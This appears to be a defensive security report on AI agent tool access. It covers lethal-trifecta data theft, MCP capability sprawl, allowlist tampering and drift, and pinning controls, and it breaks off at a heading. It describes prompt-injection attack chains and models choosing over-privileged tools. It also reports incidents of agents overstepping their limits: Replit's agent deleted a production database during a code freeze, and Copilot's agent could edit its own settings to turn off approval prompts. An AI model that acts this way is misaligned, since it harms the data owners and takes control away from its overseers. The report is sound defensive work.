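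*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models, and three of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose over-privileged tools less than 10% of the time. In *FORTIS*, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 40.3% of the skill-selection requests. The rate evidently depends a lot on how researchers build the test, so neither number is a good estimate for a deployed agent.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* also found that models switched to broader tools much more often after a tool failed. Tools fail regularly in ordinary use. If `lookup_customer` timed out, an agent that also had `export_customers` might export the entire database to find one record.

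### Why combinations matter more than single tools

Two tools can be acceptable separately and dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent can access private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

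An attacker puts instructions in untrusted content, the model follows them and reads private data, and the agent sends the data out. The attack fails if the agent reads no untrusted content that could carry an outsider's instructions, has no access to private data worth stealing, or has no channel for sending data out.

Channels for sending data out are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request is one, even if it only loads an image. A single server can also supply all three conditions. His example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues written by strangers, access private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

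More often, the conditions come from different servers. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and found that 1,062 tools, on 370 servers, could contribute to this kind of theft. Their attack chains legitimate tools with complementary functions, so it requires no hostile server. A company could review three servers one at a time, correctly find nothing wrong with any of them, and still create a route for stealing data by connecting all three.

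### From 1 combination to 60

The five-tool support agent already meets Willison's conditions. read_ticket brings in outside text, lookup_customer reads private data, and send_email sends data out. The agent has one tool of each kind, which makes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 combination.

Suppose that over the next year the company adds nine tools, each for a plausible reason.

| What the tool does | Original tools | Tools added later | Total |
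|---|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | read_ticket | read_reviews, read_forum, read_survey | 4 |
| Reads private data | lookup_customer | read_orders, read_invoices, read_contracts, read_staff_files | 5 |
| Sends data out | send_email | post_to_forum, send_text_message | 3 |
| None of these | search_manual, draft_reply | None | 2 |

The agent now has 14 tools and 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. The number of tools has nearly tripled, while the number of combinations has grown sixtyfold. Removing one sending tool leaves 4 × 5 × 2 = 40. Removing one of the tools that read private data leaves 48, and removing search_manual leaves all 60. The company would have to remove every tool of one of the three kinds in the product to eliminate all the combinations.

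The count is correct only if each tool does just one of these things, which isn't always true. Customers type some of the information in their own records, so lookup_customer could also bring in outside text. Counting it under both would give the original agent two combinations.

Having 60 combinations instead of one doesn't make theft 60 times as likely, because an attacker needs only one working path and may still find the original route through a ticket the easiest. The paths also overlap. Each sending tool is part of 20 paths, so a control on it affects all 20. The DeepLearning.AI article *MCP Poses Security Risks* describes a study that estimated how risk rises as a company connects more servers, but the researcher didn't disclose the formula, so nobody else can check the estimates.

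The count is still useful for deciding what to review. Going from zero combinations to one matters most, because it makes theft possible. Further combinations give the attacker more places to put instructions, more kinds of data to steal and more ways to get the data out. The company also has more paths to check and control.

### Harm that does not involve stealing data

Willison's conditions are about data theft, and an agent can do serious damage without meeting all of them. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) describes two incidents from July 2025. In one, someone used a pull request to insert a destructive prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant, directing it to wipe the user's files and delete cloud resources. In the other, which involved no attacker, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database containing more than 1,200 executive records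 during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes.

Security Boulevard uses these cases to argue against Meta's "Agents Rule of Two". The rule holds that the worst consequences of prompt injection can be contained by limiting an agent to two of three properties: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and either changing state or communicating externally. Security Boulevard counts only two of these in the Amazon Q case, which would make it a counterexample. However, an assistant that can delete cloud resources has access to an important system, so a stricter reading might count all three. The Replit case isn't a fair test of the rule because it didn't involve prompt injection.

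The broader criticism is sound, though. An agent that reads only trusted text but can delete a production database has none of the combinations in the table above, yet one mistaken command could still destroy the company's data. A reviewer also needs to ask how much damage an agent could do by itself.

### Three ways to measure an agent's reach

OpenAI's guide to agent security offers three measures of an agent's reach. The reachable surface is the data and systems the agent can access, the actions it can take and the places it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible under the enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before a person or another system has to make a separate decision.

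The support agent shows how these differ. Suppose its database credential covers every customer, its send_email tool accepts any address, and the company is considering requiring a person to approve each email.

| Measure | Five tools, no approval | Five tools, emails need approval | Fourteen tools, emails need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Tickets, the manual, all customer records, any email address | The same | Also reviews, survey answers, orders, invoices, contracts, staff files, the public forum and any phone number |
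| Maximum completed effect | Emails customer records to a stranger | Copies customer records into a draft | Posts private data on the public forum |
| Effective blast radius | Theft of many customers' records | Records exposed to anyone who can read drafts, plus any theft the approver misses | Public disclosure of five kinds of private data |

Requiring approval greatly reduces the five-tool agent's maximum completed effect, though its reachable surface stays the same. Some blast radius remains because the agent can still read every record and a busy approver may miss a suspicious recipient. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that drafts customer replies, noting that approving the final message doesn't undo a sensitive read or block other ways for data to leave.

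With fourteen tools, the same approval step achieves much less. Two other tools can send data out without a person's approval, so 40 of the 60 combinations remain open. A vendor could truthfully say that a person approves every email, and a buyer who asked only about email would think the agent is safer than it is.

### How common sprawl is

Noma Security tried to measure this in its spring 2026 report, *Lethal by Design*. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Noma's researchers sorted hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills into eight categories of risky capability. They found that a typical company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. Of the servers that could communicate externally, half also took in untrusted input and accessed sensitive data, so each of those servers meets Willison's three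 conditions by itself.

According to further Noma figures reported by Security Boulevard, 76% of MCP servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities, and 62% of popular skills had at least one risky characteristic. One in four popular servers allowed arbitrary code execution, so an agent could use them to run any program. The most common category was the ability to change state or data, found in 60% of servers and 57% of skills.

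Some of these figures are less alarming than they sound, because changing data is the purpose of many useful tools. Read literally, the category would include draft_reply, which saves a draft that a person can delete. The 60% and 57% figures are shares of servers and skills, not of agents, and many changes are reversible, so they do not establish Security Boulevard's conclusion that most deployed agents could cause irreversible damage. The code-execution figure is more worrying, because a tool that can run any program has almost no built-in limit.

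Noma also has a commercial interest in the problem. The blog Smart AI Agents (2026) relays a report that Noma had expanded its platform to give companies visibility into agents and MCP servers and control over their access. Zhao and colleagues, who are mostly academics, found tools that could help with data theft on a much smaller share of servers, 27.2%. The two results don't contradict each other, because Zhao and colleagues examined public servers and looked only for capabilities of that kind. Both studies measured what tools can do rather than what their users needed, so neither shows how much of the access was unnecessary.

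The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices, reports that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments. The figure comes from an online survey in January 2026 that received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells products for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results.

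The headline is slightly misleading. In the survey, 82% of respondents said they had discovered at least one previously unknown agent during the past year, and 41% said this had happened several times. Those agents are now known, though there may well be others. The finding matters for sprawl because a company can't reduce the access of an agent it doesn't know it has. It also casts doubt on the high confidence that 68% of respondents expressed in their visibility into agents.

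An agent that has outlived its purpose needs no capabilities, so any credential it keeps adds to sprawl. In the Cloud Security Alliance's full survey report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of respondents said they review agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them.

The survey's figure for harm is harder to rely on. It found that 65% of respondents had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. Five days before announcing this, the Alliance had published another survey, this one commissioned by Zenity. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) put the figure for security incidents involving agents at 47%. The gap could come from the samples or from what each survey counted as an incident, but it is too large for a buyer to treat either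 number as precise.

Reco, another security vendor, used records from its own platform instead of asking people. According to SC Media, Reco found that IT departments had no oversight of 80% of the AI tools employees used, including browser extensions and MCP servers. The agreement between different methods makes it more likely that many companies have lost track of their AI tools. But Noma, Token Security, Zenity and Reco all sell products for this problem, so the same result from independent researchers would be stronger evidence.

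### Whether agents need broad access to be useful

Many agents can't do their jobs without the combination Willison warns about. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents anytime soon?* that people don't fully appreciate how much it restricts the use of agents. The support agent, for example, has to read tickets written by customers, use private records to answer them, and send the replies outside the company. A rule against combining all three would prevent it from handling tickets by itself.

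Tight restrictions can also backfire. OpenAI warns that users may turn to less governed alternatives if controls make legitimate work difficult. A company that refused every request for a new tool might end up with more unknown agents like those in the Alliance's survey.

These are good arguments for the access a task requires, but not for the rest. The support agent needs one way to reply to customers. If it answers tickets by email, removing post_to_forum and send_text_message takes away nothing it needs and eliminates 40 of its 60 combinations. The company could also let the agent draft replies and have a person send them, which would still save much of the work while removing the agent's own outward channel.

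The argument for broad access is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can predict what its next task will need. A narrow set of tools would often stop it from working, and constant permission requests would annoy its user. But each request still requires a decision about how much access it justifies, and the *FORTIS* results suggest that the model shouldn't make that decision alone. Granting temporary extra access when a task requires it is more promising, and OpenAI prefers this to permanently expanding what an agent can do.

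TechInformed reports that the US security agencies CISA and the NSA, with counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advise organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and avoid giving them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies would put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and evaluation methods improve. Restricting access this way means giving up some useful work, but we can't tell how much from the capability counts and surveys, because they didn't measure what the agents accomplished with their access. For an agent with a fixed job, a company can find out by removing a tool and seeing whether any work stops.

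## Allowlist tampering: how the list of permitted tools changes without permission

If the company removes post_to_forum from the allowlist because its support agent doesn't need the tool, that only helps while the list stays as the company left it.

An allowlist can fail in three ways. Someone or something without authority can edit it. An attacker can replace the tool an entry refers to without changing the list itself. Or an authorised person can widen the list without anyone reviewing the change. This third case is called drift rather than tampering because the person had the right to make the change, but it can leave the agent with the same extra permissions.

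### Where allowlists are and when software reads them

The best-documented allowlists belong to coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and the agents in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* covers the VS Code agents.

| What the list covers | Example | Location | When the software checks it |
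|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | MCP servers in Claude Code | Settings files on the user's machine, or central company settings | Before a server loads, and again when a user reconnects it |
| Tools | Permission rules in Claude Code | The same kinds of settings | Before a tool call |
| Shell commands | Terminal rules in VS Code | The user's settings | Before a command runs |
| Destinations | Web addresses in VS Code | The user's settings | Before a request goes out |

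For the support agent, the last row would also include the addresses to which send_email may write.

A company may need several of these lists. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* treats making a tool available and approving a specific use of it as separate decisions. A server can therefore be on the approved list while some of its tools still need a person to approve each call.

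Where the allowlist is stored matters because a settings file is often easier to change than the software that reads it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, so an instruction in a prompt can't alter them. An attacker who wants to alter them needs access to the settings.

Some products also approve certain calls before they check the allowlist. In VS Code sessions with GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, the software can approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it evaluates the terminal rules. (A sandbox restricts which files and networks a command can reach.) According to Microsoft, the command then runs without a prompt even if a rule requires one.

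Deleting an allowlist can expand an agent's access more than adding entries to it. If no settings file contains an allowlist for servers, Claude Code loads every server that the list of forbidden servers doesn't block, according to Anthropic. Amp, another coding agent, allows all servers if the address of the company's registry is cleared, according to its documentation, *MCP Registry Allowlist*. But Amp blocks every server if it can't reach the registry, so a test that only breaks the connection would miss what happens when someone removes the address.

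A correction may also take time to reach a running agent. When an administrator removes a server that the company provides centrally, Claude Code disconnects it from interactive sessions once they read the new settings. Non-interactive runs, which nobody is watching, keep the server until they end, according to Anthropic.

### What an entry is bound to

An allowlist entry permits whatever matches it, so how well it protects depends on what the software compares. When the company approves the server behind lookup_customer, it could record the server's name, its web address, the command that starts it, or an exact version of its code.

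| The entry records | What can change while the entry still matches |
|---|---|
| A name chosen by the user | The whole server |
| A web address | The server's code, tools and descriptions |
| An exact command with its arguments | The program's files and the environment in which it runs |
| A package name | The version of the package |
| An exact tool definition | The code behind the definition |
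| An exact package version | Any outside service that the package contacts |

A server's name is the weakest way to identify it in an allowlist. Anthropic warns that an entry with only a server's name is "not a security control", because a user can give any server the name `github`. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) gives the same warning about Copilot and recommends matching servers by address or exact command.

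A buyer can't rely on the word "allowlist", because two companies could both have a Copilot allowlist and have very different protection. The first version, described in GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025), compared only the identifiers of local servers, and GitHub planned stricter matching for that October. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* still describes the registry-based list as matching only names or identifiers, a check that users can get around by editing configuration files. GitHub now recommends a centrally managed settings file instead.

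Matching an exact command is stronger but still incomplete. Claude Code compares every argument in order, but not environment variables, the values a program reads from its surroundings when it starts. Anthropic notes that some of these variables change what a program loads. Amp blocks servers whose settings include such variables.

An attacker may also be able to change the environment after the program is approved. Debian's *CVE-2026-22708* records such a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Before version 2.3, some built-in shell commands could run without being on the allowlist. An attacker could inject text that made the agent use them to alter the environment, and so influence commands that the user trusted.

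Amp's allowlist entries for local servers specify only a package name, so approval covers every version. If a company had approved postmark-mcp under such a rule, the hostile version 1.0.16 would have matched, just like the fifteen versions before it.

A wildcard has a similar effect on tools. According to Anthropic, one rule in Claude Code can approve every tool from a named server. Such a rule for the support agent's database server would cover lookup_customer now, and would also cover export_customers as soon as the server adds it.

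### When an approved entry changes its meaning

Security engineers call the underlying flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A program checks something once and uses it later without checking again, so an attacker can change it in between. The change can happen on the publisher's side, when an approved tool becomes malicious, or inside a company's own configuration.

The clearest example is a flaw in Cursor that Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu described in *CVE-2025-54136* (2025). Cursor asked the user to approve an MCP server but tied the approval to the server's name, so the approval still applied if the command behind that name later changed. Since version 1.3, Cursor has required new approval for any change to the configuration, even an added space.

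The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed write access to a shared code repository or to the victim's machine. An assessment by the US agency CISA, added to the record in August 2025, listed no exploitation. The case is good evidence that a product can let modified server definitions bypass re-approval, but not that attackers were using the flaw.

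The fix compares the text of the configuration. If an entry identifies a package only by name, that text doesn't change when the publisher releases a new version, so the user would see no prompt.

According to Vulners' 2026 advisory *CVE-2026-56074*, versions of the agent software PraxionAI before 1.5.128 saved approvals by tool name and ignored the arguments. Approving one harmless command therefore also approved later commands through the same tool, including ones that could expose credentials.

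CraftedSignal (2026) reports that Claude Code versions earlier than 2.1.53 applied a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project (CVE-2026-33068). The settings in a hostile project could therefore grant it permissions before the user had decided.

### Whether trusting a project should cover later changes

Vendors disagree with some researchers about how long an approval should last. In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their coding agents ask the user to trust a project folder once, then load later changes to its configuration without asking again. All three closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*.

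Anthropic holds that a user who trusts a project also trusts the continuing integrity of its files. It gave the same answer to a separate report from the researcher felixbillieres. Anthropic reasoned that anyone who can change a project's configuration, for example through an accepted code change, already has significant trust within that project. OpenAI added that users could tire of repeated prompts and stop reading them.

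The vendors have a point, because a developer who downloads a project usually runs its code eventually, so someone who can alter the project may have other ways to attack that developer. OpenAI's concern is also reasonable.

But the people who can alter a project change over time. An approval given in January also covers changes made by a contractor who joins in July, or by a thief with a stolen account. The dialog gives the user no reason to expect this. Mindgard also argues that agent configuration rarely changes, so users would seldom see a prompt even if every change required one. It offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible for settled projects. OpenAI's agent already computes a fingerprint of the project configuration, which it could use to detect changes.

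One of Mindgard's comparisons seems outdated. It praised VS Code for requiring confirmation whenever a server's configuration changes. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* now explains that server configurations stored in a project inherit the user's trust in the project and can start without a separate prompt. Microsoft tells users to review those files first, including changes made by other people.

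Asking for approval again when someone changes a file that can start programs seems worth the small interruption. The vendors' position is more reasonable for a project with one developer than for one with fifty.

### Agents that can edit their own permissions

An agent that can write files may be able to change the file that restricts it. CVE-2025-53773 is a well-known example. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, explains that Copilot's agent in VS Code could edit project files without approval, including a settings file that could turn off the approval prompts. Hostile text could therefore lead the agent to remove its own checks. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025, and VS Code now requires approval for edits to sensitive files.

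A buyer searching vulnerability records could easily miss this case. *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, carries the official description, which mentions command injection but not approval settings.

Similar flaws have continued to appear:

- **Claude Code before 2.1.2.** The sandbox protected one settings file but not another if that file was missing at startup. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create it and affect what ran outside after a restart, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026).
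- **Cursor before 2.5.** The agent could write to settings of Git, the version-control program, that Cursor had not properly protected. Git would later act on them outside the sandbox, as GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) records.
- **Cursor before 3.0.0.** Cursor could run commands from a settings file that belonged to Claude, without asking for approval of its own. This flaw is the subject of Vulners' *CVE-2026-48124 Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration*.

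In each case, the vendor's protection missed a file. A vendor that protects settings file by file has to know every file that can affect the agent, including those that don't exist yet and those that belong to other products. Developers often run several agents in the same project folder, and Embrace The Red warns that one agent could rewrite another's list of approved commands.

Vendors now protect many of these files by default. Anthropic says a project's settings files can't start a Claude Code session in the mode that skips permission checks. In most modes, writes to protected locations also need more than routine automatic approval. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists editor settings and Git files among those an agent can't change without explicit approval. Cursor's documentation, as copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), has the same rule for configuration files.

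Microsoft cautions that requiring approval for sensitive edits doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by shell commands or other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass the requirement. For example, a rule that covers only the editing tool won't stop an agent from changing the settings file through a shell command. Denying the agent's account write permission to that file is much safer.

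Most fixed-purpose agents are less exposed. An agent edits the allowlist by making a call, so an injected instruction can cause an edit only if that call is already in R, the set of calls that can happen. None of the support agent's five tools can write to a settings file, so a hostile ticket could misuse send_email but couldn't change the list. To change it, the attacker would have to compromise an employee, the administrator's account or the machine. If the company gave the agent a general file-writing tool or a shell, a hostile ticket might be able to change the list, so capability sprawl can cause tampering as well as result from it.

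### Drift

Allowlist drift usually begins when an agent asks for permission, the user grants it, and the product offers to save the answer. In VS Code, "Always Allow" saves the approval for future sessions. For a shell command, the user can approve just the beginning of the command, and according to Microsoft, that approval also covers other arguments.

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files that developers had published on GitHub and counted what they allowed without a permission prompt.

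| Permission | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files with a command that can also run other programs | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Contact any web address with a common download tool | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| At least one rule that forbids something | 1.1% |

If an allowlist lets an agent run any Python program, most of the other entries are irrelevant, because a program can delete files or contact a server without using any other tool. The length of an allowlist is therefore a poor guide to how much it permits.

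UpGuard's sample isn't representative. Developers normally keep these files private, and those who publish them may be less careful or may work mostly on personal projects. The files also show each list at only one moment, so we can't tell whether it grew slowly or began with broad permissions. The files do show that many developers end up with broad lists and rarely add prohibitions.

A company's list of permitted servers can widen in the same way. Unless an administrator locks the list, Claude Code merges it with each user's own, and Anthropic acknowledges that this lets users broaden what the company permits. In Copilot, an administrator can let teams define their own lists on top of the company's baseline, but GitHub says a server must pass every layer of policy that applies.

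A software update can also change what an agent may do while the list stays the same. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked the servers in a company's managed file against its allowlist. Later versions exempt most of those servers from this check. If a company had used the allowlist to keep some of them switched off, they would load after the upgrade "with no prompt or notice", according to Anthropic, which advises administrators to block those servers explicitly before users upgrade.

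A vendor's built-in allowlist can also be too broad. In September 2026, the security company HiddenLayer published an advisory about Mistral Vibe, a coding agent that automatically approves certain read-only commands. The product didn't confine 31 of these commands to the project folder, so the agent could reach files anywhere on the machine.

Drift and tampering can produce identical allowlists. A reviewer who finds an entry for post_to_forum can't tell from the entry alone whether a manager added it for a product launch or an attacker added it last night. The reviewer also needs a record of who made the change and who approved it.

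### From tampering to the other two threats

Suppose the company runs three agents, for support, refunds and sales, and all three read the same configuration. An attacker takes over the account of an employee who can edit it.

An attacker can tamper with the allowlist to admit a hostile tool. The allowlist would normally block a courier-tracking server that nobody had approved. With one added entry, the server connects and its descriptions enter the context of every agent that loads it. The attacker can then attempt any form of tool injection, including inventing rules about send_email. Cursor had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-54135). SecurityWeek reported that Cursor didn't require approval when its agent created the file that lists MCP servers, so injected text could lead the agent to add a new server, which Cursor would then run.

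An attacker can also remove checks on tools the company already uses. Suppose the allowlist lets send_email write only to the address on the ticket. If the attacker removes that restriction, the agent can email anyone, though its inventory of tools looks the same. In CVE-2025-53773, a broader case, a single setting removed the approval step from all tools at once. Through such changes, an attacker can quickly and deliberately give an agent access that it would have taken months to gain through ordinary sprawl.

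Finally, a changed configuration affects every later run, even after the company has deleted the injected ticket that changed it. The ticket itself normally affects only the run that reads it. MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* describes this as technique AML.T0081 in the ATLAS catalogue. The changes can persist beyond a single agent and affect all agents that use the same configuration. If the company's three agents share it and each handle 200 requests a day, one edit applies to 600 runs a day until somebody finds it.

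Managing the list centrally makes it harder for a user or a local agent to change, but a successful attack on the central system has wider effects. Anthropic lets only an organisation's owners control its server-managed settings and warns that changes apply to all users. GitHub's managed list is a file in a company repository, so anyone who can commit to the default branch may be able to change the policy for the whole company.

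Restoring the list doesn't recall emails that have already been sent, and an attacker may have copied credentials while the list was altered. Microsoft reminds users that resetting approvals doesn't revoke credentials, and that they must revoke them through the service that issued them.

### How much tampering adds when credentials are narrow

These effects are limited because, under the earlier formula R = E ∩ A ∩ C, enlarging the allowlist (A) adds to R only calls that the tools already offer (E) and that the credentials and target systems already accept (C). If C is small, a large change to the list may add very few calls.

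Suppose the company has 10,000 customers. The enforcement point lets the support agent look up only the customer who filed the ticket and use send_email to email only that customer. The table compares two database credentials, one that gives access to every record and one that the company issues for the current customer alone.

| Change to the allowlist | Added to R with the broad credential | Added to R with the narrow credential |
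|---|---|---|
| Removes the check on customer numbers | 9,999 lookups | None |
| Permits export_customers | An export of the whole database | None |
| Removes the check on recipients | Email to any address | Email to any address |
| Permits a hostile server | Calls to the attacker's tools | Calls to the attacker's tools |

The narrow credential makes the changes in the top two rows harmless. It doesn't prevent the others, because the company's mail system will accept nearly any recipient and the attacker's server will accept whatever the agent sends. But it limits the damage, since the agent can pass on only one customer's record per ticket instead of 10,000. Narrow credentials therefore make tampering nearly harmless for tools whose target systems check each request, but only reduce the harm for tools that send data out.

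It also fails when an entry starts a program on the agent's own machine, as in the Cursor flaws. The program can act without the model proposing any call, and is limited only by the permissions of the account that runs it. On a developer's laptop, that account may hold passwords, cloud credentials and access to all the developer's projects. UpGuard notes that a permission granted in a small personal project can let the agent change the same developer's other repositories, because the credential covers them all. Narrowing the database credential doesn't prevent this, so the company would also have to run the agent under an account that can reach little else.

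## Controls on which tools an agent can see and use

Narrow credentials limit what an attacker gains by altering the allowlist, but they don't keep a hostile server off the list or stop a poisoned tool description from reaching the model. To do that, the company has to control the tool set by knowing which tools it approved, noticing when one of them changes, and keeping the list where neither the agent nor its user can edit it.

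### A registry of approved tools

A registry is a catalogue of the servers or tools a company has reviewed, and an allowlist is the policy that decides which of them may run. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* draws this distinction, which matters because a registry blocks nothing by itself. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that when a registry exists only as a document, agents can still discover and call tools that nobody has reviewed. AWS places a shared list that depends on reviewers' discipline at the second of five maturity levels.

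Each entry should record enough for someone to decide later whether the approval still makes sense. AWS asks for a pinned version, the tool's permissions, the kind of data it handles and an expiry date for the review. Microsoft also wants a named owner for every third-party server before it goes into production. The entry for send_email might list the head of customer support as its owner, state that the tool handles personal data, and expire after six months.

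The expiry date helps limit capability sprawl. If software automatically removes expired entries, as AWS recommends at its highest level, an abandoned plug-in disappears unless somebody asks to keep it.

A registry can't cover servers that employees never reported, so the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends regularly scanning the company's network for unauthorised MCP servers. It also advises comparing each scan with earlier ones, because servers may change the ports they use.

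### What a signature establishes

A digital signature is a value that a publisher computes from a file and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. When the company approves a tool, it can record the publisher's public key, and the enforcement point can then reject any version without a signature that this key verifies.

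Requiring a publisher's signature helps against impostors. Whoever copied Postmark's email server could not have signed the copy with Postmark's key, so a company that required Postmark's signature would have rejected the package. But a signature is no evidence that a tool is safe, because a malicious publisher can sign its own code and a thief can sign with a key stolen from an honest publisher.

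*Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)* proposes adding this kind of protection to MCP. According to SecureW2's *MCP Rug Pull Attacks*, publishers would sign every tool definition and issue a new signed version for any change, and a mismatch between version hashes would force a new approval. The hash check is important because an attacker who controls the publisher's key can produce a valid signature for a changed definition but can't make it match the old hash.

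### Pinning send_email

Software usually pins a tool to its approved version with a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from text of any length. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can practically construct a second text with the same fingerprint.

Suppose an outside mail provider runs the server behind send_email. On day 1, the tool's owner reads and approves its definition. Software then puts the name, description, input format and server address in a fixed order, hashes them and stores the hash in the registry. The fixed order prevents a false alarm when the server sends the same fields in a different sequence. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

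| Day | Description from the server | Hash | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sends an email to one recipient." | 4f1c…a9 | The owner approves the tool and the registry stores the hash |
| 2 to 6 | The same | 4f1c…a9 | The hashes match, so the model receives the definition |
| 7 | The same, plus a sentence about copying refund messages to an archive | b730…2e | The hashes differ, so the enforcement point withholds the tool and alerts the owner |

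Access controls must block a disallowed tool's definition before it reaches the model. A poisoned description can influence an agent that never calls the tool, so a check that runs only when the model proposes a call is too late. A gateway between the agent and the server can remove a disallowed tool, such as send_email, from the tool list before the agent receives it.

A changed hash shows that something changed but not whether the change is hostile, so the owner has to compare the two descriptions and ask the provider whose archive it is. If the archive belongs to the company and the rule is genuine, the owner approves the new text and its hash replaces the old one. Until then, the agent can draft replies but can't send them.

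The server address belongs in the hash because tool names aren't unique across servers. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends unique names only within a single server, so another server could offer its own send_email tool. It also warns against using a server's self-reported name to tell servers apart.

These four fields are the minimum, but hashing the whole definition is safer. A definition can also contain a display title, an output format and annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". A post on the protocol's official blog describes annotations as hints that applications must not trust unless they trust the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the hash leaves out the annotations, a publisher could relabel a tool that deletes records as read-only, and the pin would still match. An application that skips its approval prompt for read-only tools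 would then run that tool without asking the user.

In a small test in jkelly-dev1's *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, a pin that covered only what the approval dialog had shown caught one of eight cases. The developer chose the cases, so the ratio doesn't apply to attacks in general, but the test illustrates how a product can truthfully advertise pinning and still miss most changes.

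### What a pin can't detect

Pinning a tool's definition detects changes to what the publisher wrote about the tool, but not changes to the tool's behavior. If the mail provider changes its code on day 10 to keep a copy of every message, the definition stays the same and the hashes still match.

A company can also pin the code of a package that runs on its own machines. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp by its hash would not have received the hostile version 1.0.16 until somebody approved it. A company can't hash a remote server's code because it never receives that code. NSA recommends running servers locally where possible, which lets the company pin their code, although a local package may still contact an outside service that can change.

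Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, propose a way to close this gap. Their example is a tool whose description promises to write a file, while its code also records the size of each file in a metrics system. Their method has three parts:

- Software analyses the tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or contacting the network.
- Sandboxes inside the tool restrict each effect according to a policy that the agent's application sends with the call.
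- Remote attestation, a technique by which a machine proves which program it is running, ties the live server to the code that the software analysed.

The last part of the method provides what a pin lacks, but the publisher has to add the sandboxes and submit the code to analysis. Adam and colleagues also exclude attacks on the server's host machine and have run only preliminary experiments with one real server. For most remote tools today, a company still has to trust the operator and limit what it sends to the tool.

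### Keeping the allowlist out of reach

Pinning fails if an attacker can replace the stored hash, so the company has to keep the allowlist and its hashes where neither the agent nor its user can change them. For the support agent, a natural place for them is a gateway that carries all its tool traffic and runs under a different account. This separation is harder for a coding agent because it runs on a developer's own machine. Vendors of coding agents now offer central allowlists, though their gaps differ.

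| Product | Strictest documented control | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A file that fixes the whole set of servers | Administrators can't deliver the file through Anthropic's server-managed settings |
| GitHub Copilot | A managed settings file that matches servers by address, exact command or name | An older method, based on a registry, is weaker and still available |
| Amp | A company registry that limits which servers load | An administrator can apply it to selected users, which leaves the others unrestricted |
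| Cline | Settings that block local servers and users' own remote servers | Another documented setup leaves local servers unrestricted |

Claude Code's file is called managed-mcp.json. While it is in place, users can't add or use any other server, including servers that arrive with plug-ins, according to the vendor blog StackOne, which quotes Anthropic's documentation. Administrators install the file in a system folder through device-management software. Writing to that folder normally requires administrator rights, so the protection is weaker on a laptop whose user has them.

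Companies can also send policy from Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic says these settings apply to everyone in the organisation and can't yet differ by group. A company that relies on them has to permit every tool server that any team needs, so the support team's allowlist includes the engineers' servers. Anthropic also says that, by default, Claude Code uses one source of managed policy on a machine and ignores the rest. An administrator who puts the allowlist in one source and other restrictions in another may find that only one of them applies.

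Copilot's managed list became generally available in August 2026. GitHub says that users can't override the list, and that web addresses are converted to a standard form before they are compared, so a user can't evade a block by writing the same address differently. GitHub acknowledges that the older method's "Registry only" setting can't yet prevent someone from installing a server that isn't in the registry.

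The allowlists in Copilot and Claude Code identify servers, so they would accept the mail provider's new description on day 7. A company that uses these lists still needs another way to pin tool definitions, such as a gateway or a dedicated scanner.

### Changing the list, and refusing when it fails

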